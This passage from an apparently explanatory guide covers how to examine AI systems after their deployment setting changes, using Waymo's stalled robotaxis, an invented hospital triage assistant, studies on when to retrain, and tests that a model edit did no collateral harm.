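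Waymo at first withheld even the number of stops as a trade secret, Axios reported in *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the total three weeks later, but the city still has no access to the durations and locations of the stops. At a March hearing, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but it declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars.

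The California Public Utilities Commission approved a larger service area for Waymo in August, in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Commission staff had asked Waymo to describe its procedures for major disruptions, but they assessed only whether its passenger safety plan met the rules, so the approval is not evidence that the new measures work. The best-supported finding to record for this case is that a designed procedure was outdated. Missing information likely contributed, and the cause of individual stops is undetermined.

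### What the report should record

A finding is useful to others only if they can repeat the tests behind it. The record for the invented hospital might look like this:

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| System | Triage assistant, version 3.2; identical copies from the vendor |
| Dates | Training data end in June 2025; new ambulance service starts in March 2026; tests run from 4 to 8 May 2026 |
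| Rule | Arrival by ambulance adds 85 points to the share of minor cases marked "urgent" |
| Probes and runs | 100 notes in four versions, ten runs each; 100 runs for each notice; full wording attached |
| Labels | Seven ambulance patients chosen at random, two of them urgent; doctors did not see the assistant's marks |
| Finding | Missing information explains 50 of 90 errors; adherence explains 21 to 40 |
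| Rejected explanations | Effect of extra text: 89 errors after an irrelevant notice |
| Still open | Whether the assistant weighs evidence or follows any announcement |
| Valid until | The next software version, a change in ambulance services, or 4 August 2026 |

The report should give the exact wording of every notice, because a single sentence can reverse a result, as it did with the coding agents that followed outdated instruction files. It should also list each explanation the examiner rejected and the result that ruled it out, so that if someone later finds a fault in the irrelevant notice, for example, readers can see which conclusion depends on it.

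### When to repeat the examination

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that evaluations expire, and that reports should state how long an evaluation is valid and what would trigger a new one. This matters most for systems that keep learning in use, because they gradually diverge from the version that was tested. The article suggests keeping logs of what these systems learn from each update. An evaluation of a fixed system can also expire if the setting changes, as when a hospital using the system changes.

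It may be better to test again on a regular schedule than to wait for an alarm. Katz favours triggers based on evidence and costs over a calendar, but *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) found that a calendar often did better than simple triggers. The study simulated data streams that changed partway through and limited the number of retrainings. For models that stayed fixed between retrainings, a regular schedule beat both an error-rate trigger and a statistical change detector after abrupt and gradual changes. On artificial data, the advantage was 8.6 percentage points for abrupt changes and 9.8 to 16.0 for gradual ones. The triggers did better only when conditions alternated between two states.

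The error-rate trigger used most of its retrainings on random fluctuations before the real change, and the detector tended to miss gradual changes. Dasari also tested a set of fraud records in which 190 of 428 features had shifted without any consistent loss of accuracy. On those records, the detector used up every retraining on false alarms in 51 of 54 trial configurations.

These results don't refute Katz, because Katz's trigger uses a calibrated probability of change and the costs, and Dasari's triggers used neither. Dasari's models were also simple and received the right answer immediately after each prediction, which a hospital doesn't. But an examiner without a calibrated probability shouldn't rely on alarms alone. The invented hospital could label a small random sample every month and repeat the full examination after a software update, a known change in ambulance services or a failed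 sequential test. Katz likewise suggests assuming a higher chance of change around events such as new policies and product launches.

### Checking that the remedy did no harm

A remedy can stop the old errors and cause new ones elsewhere. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, tested for this when they edited three small coding models to stop them from using outdated functions. They compared ten editing methods on four criteria:

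- Effectiveness: the model uses the new function in the case that prompted the edit.
- Generalisation: it also does so when the same code is written differently.
- Portability: it does so in different code that used to bring out the same outdated function.
- Specificity: its output on unrelated code stays the same.

The method that did best on the first three criteria did poorly on specificity because it also altered parts of the model that held general knowledge. When Lin and colleagues restricted the edits to layers that mattered mainly for the function in question, specificity improved by 45.5% to 79.1%, depending on the model, and the other results stayed about as good.

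For the triage assistant, the examiner can test whether the remedy works on the original notes, reworded notes, and notes for new ambulance patients with minor complaints. Walk-ins can serve as the unrelated cases in the specificity test. But ambulance patients who really are urgent are most at risk, and that test would miss any harm to them because their cases are closely related to the ones the remedy targets.

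Suppose the assistant marks 97 of 100 serious ambulance notes as urgent before retraining and 91 afterwards. The examiner should compare the results note by note. If seven notes lost the urgent mark and one gained it, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be 18/256, or 7%, if changes in both directions were equally likely. This isn't conclusive evidence of harm, but it doesn't justify releasing the new version. The examiner should test more notes, because even a perfect result on 100 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%.

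The vendor may also sell the assistant to hospitals where 80% of ambulance patients are still urgent. Before sending them the retrained version, the vendor should test it on recent labelled cases from those hospitals, including enough urgent ambulance patients to reveal a rise in missed cases.
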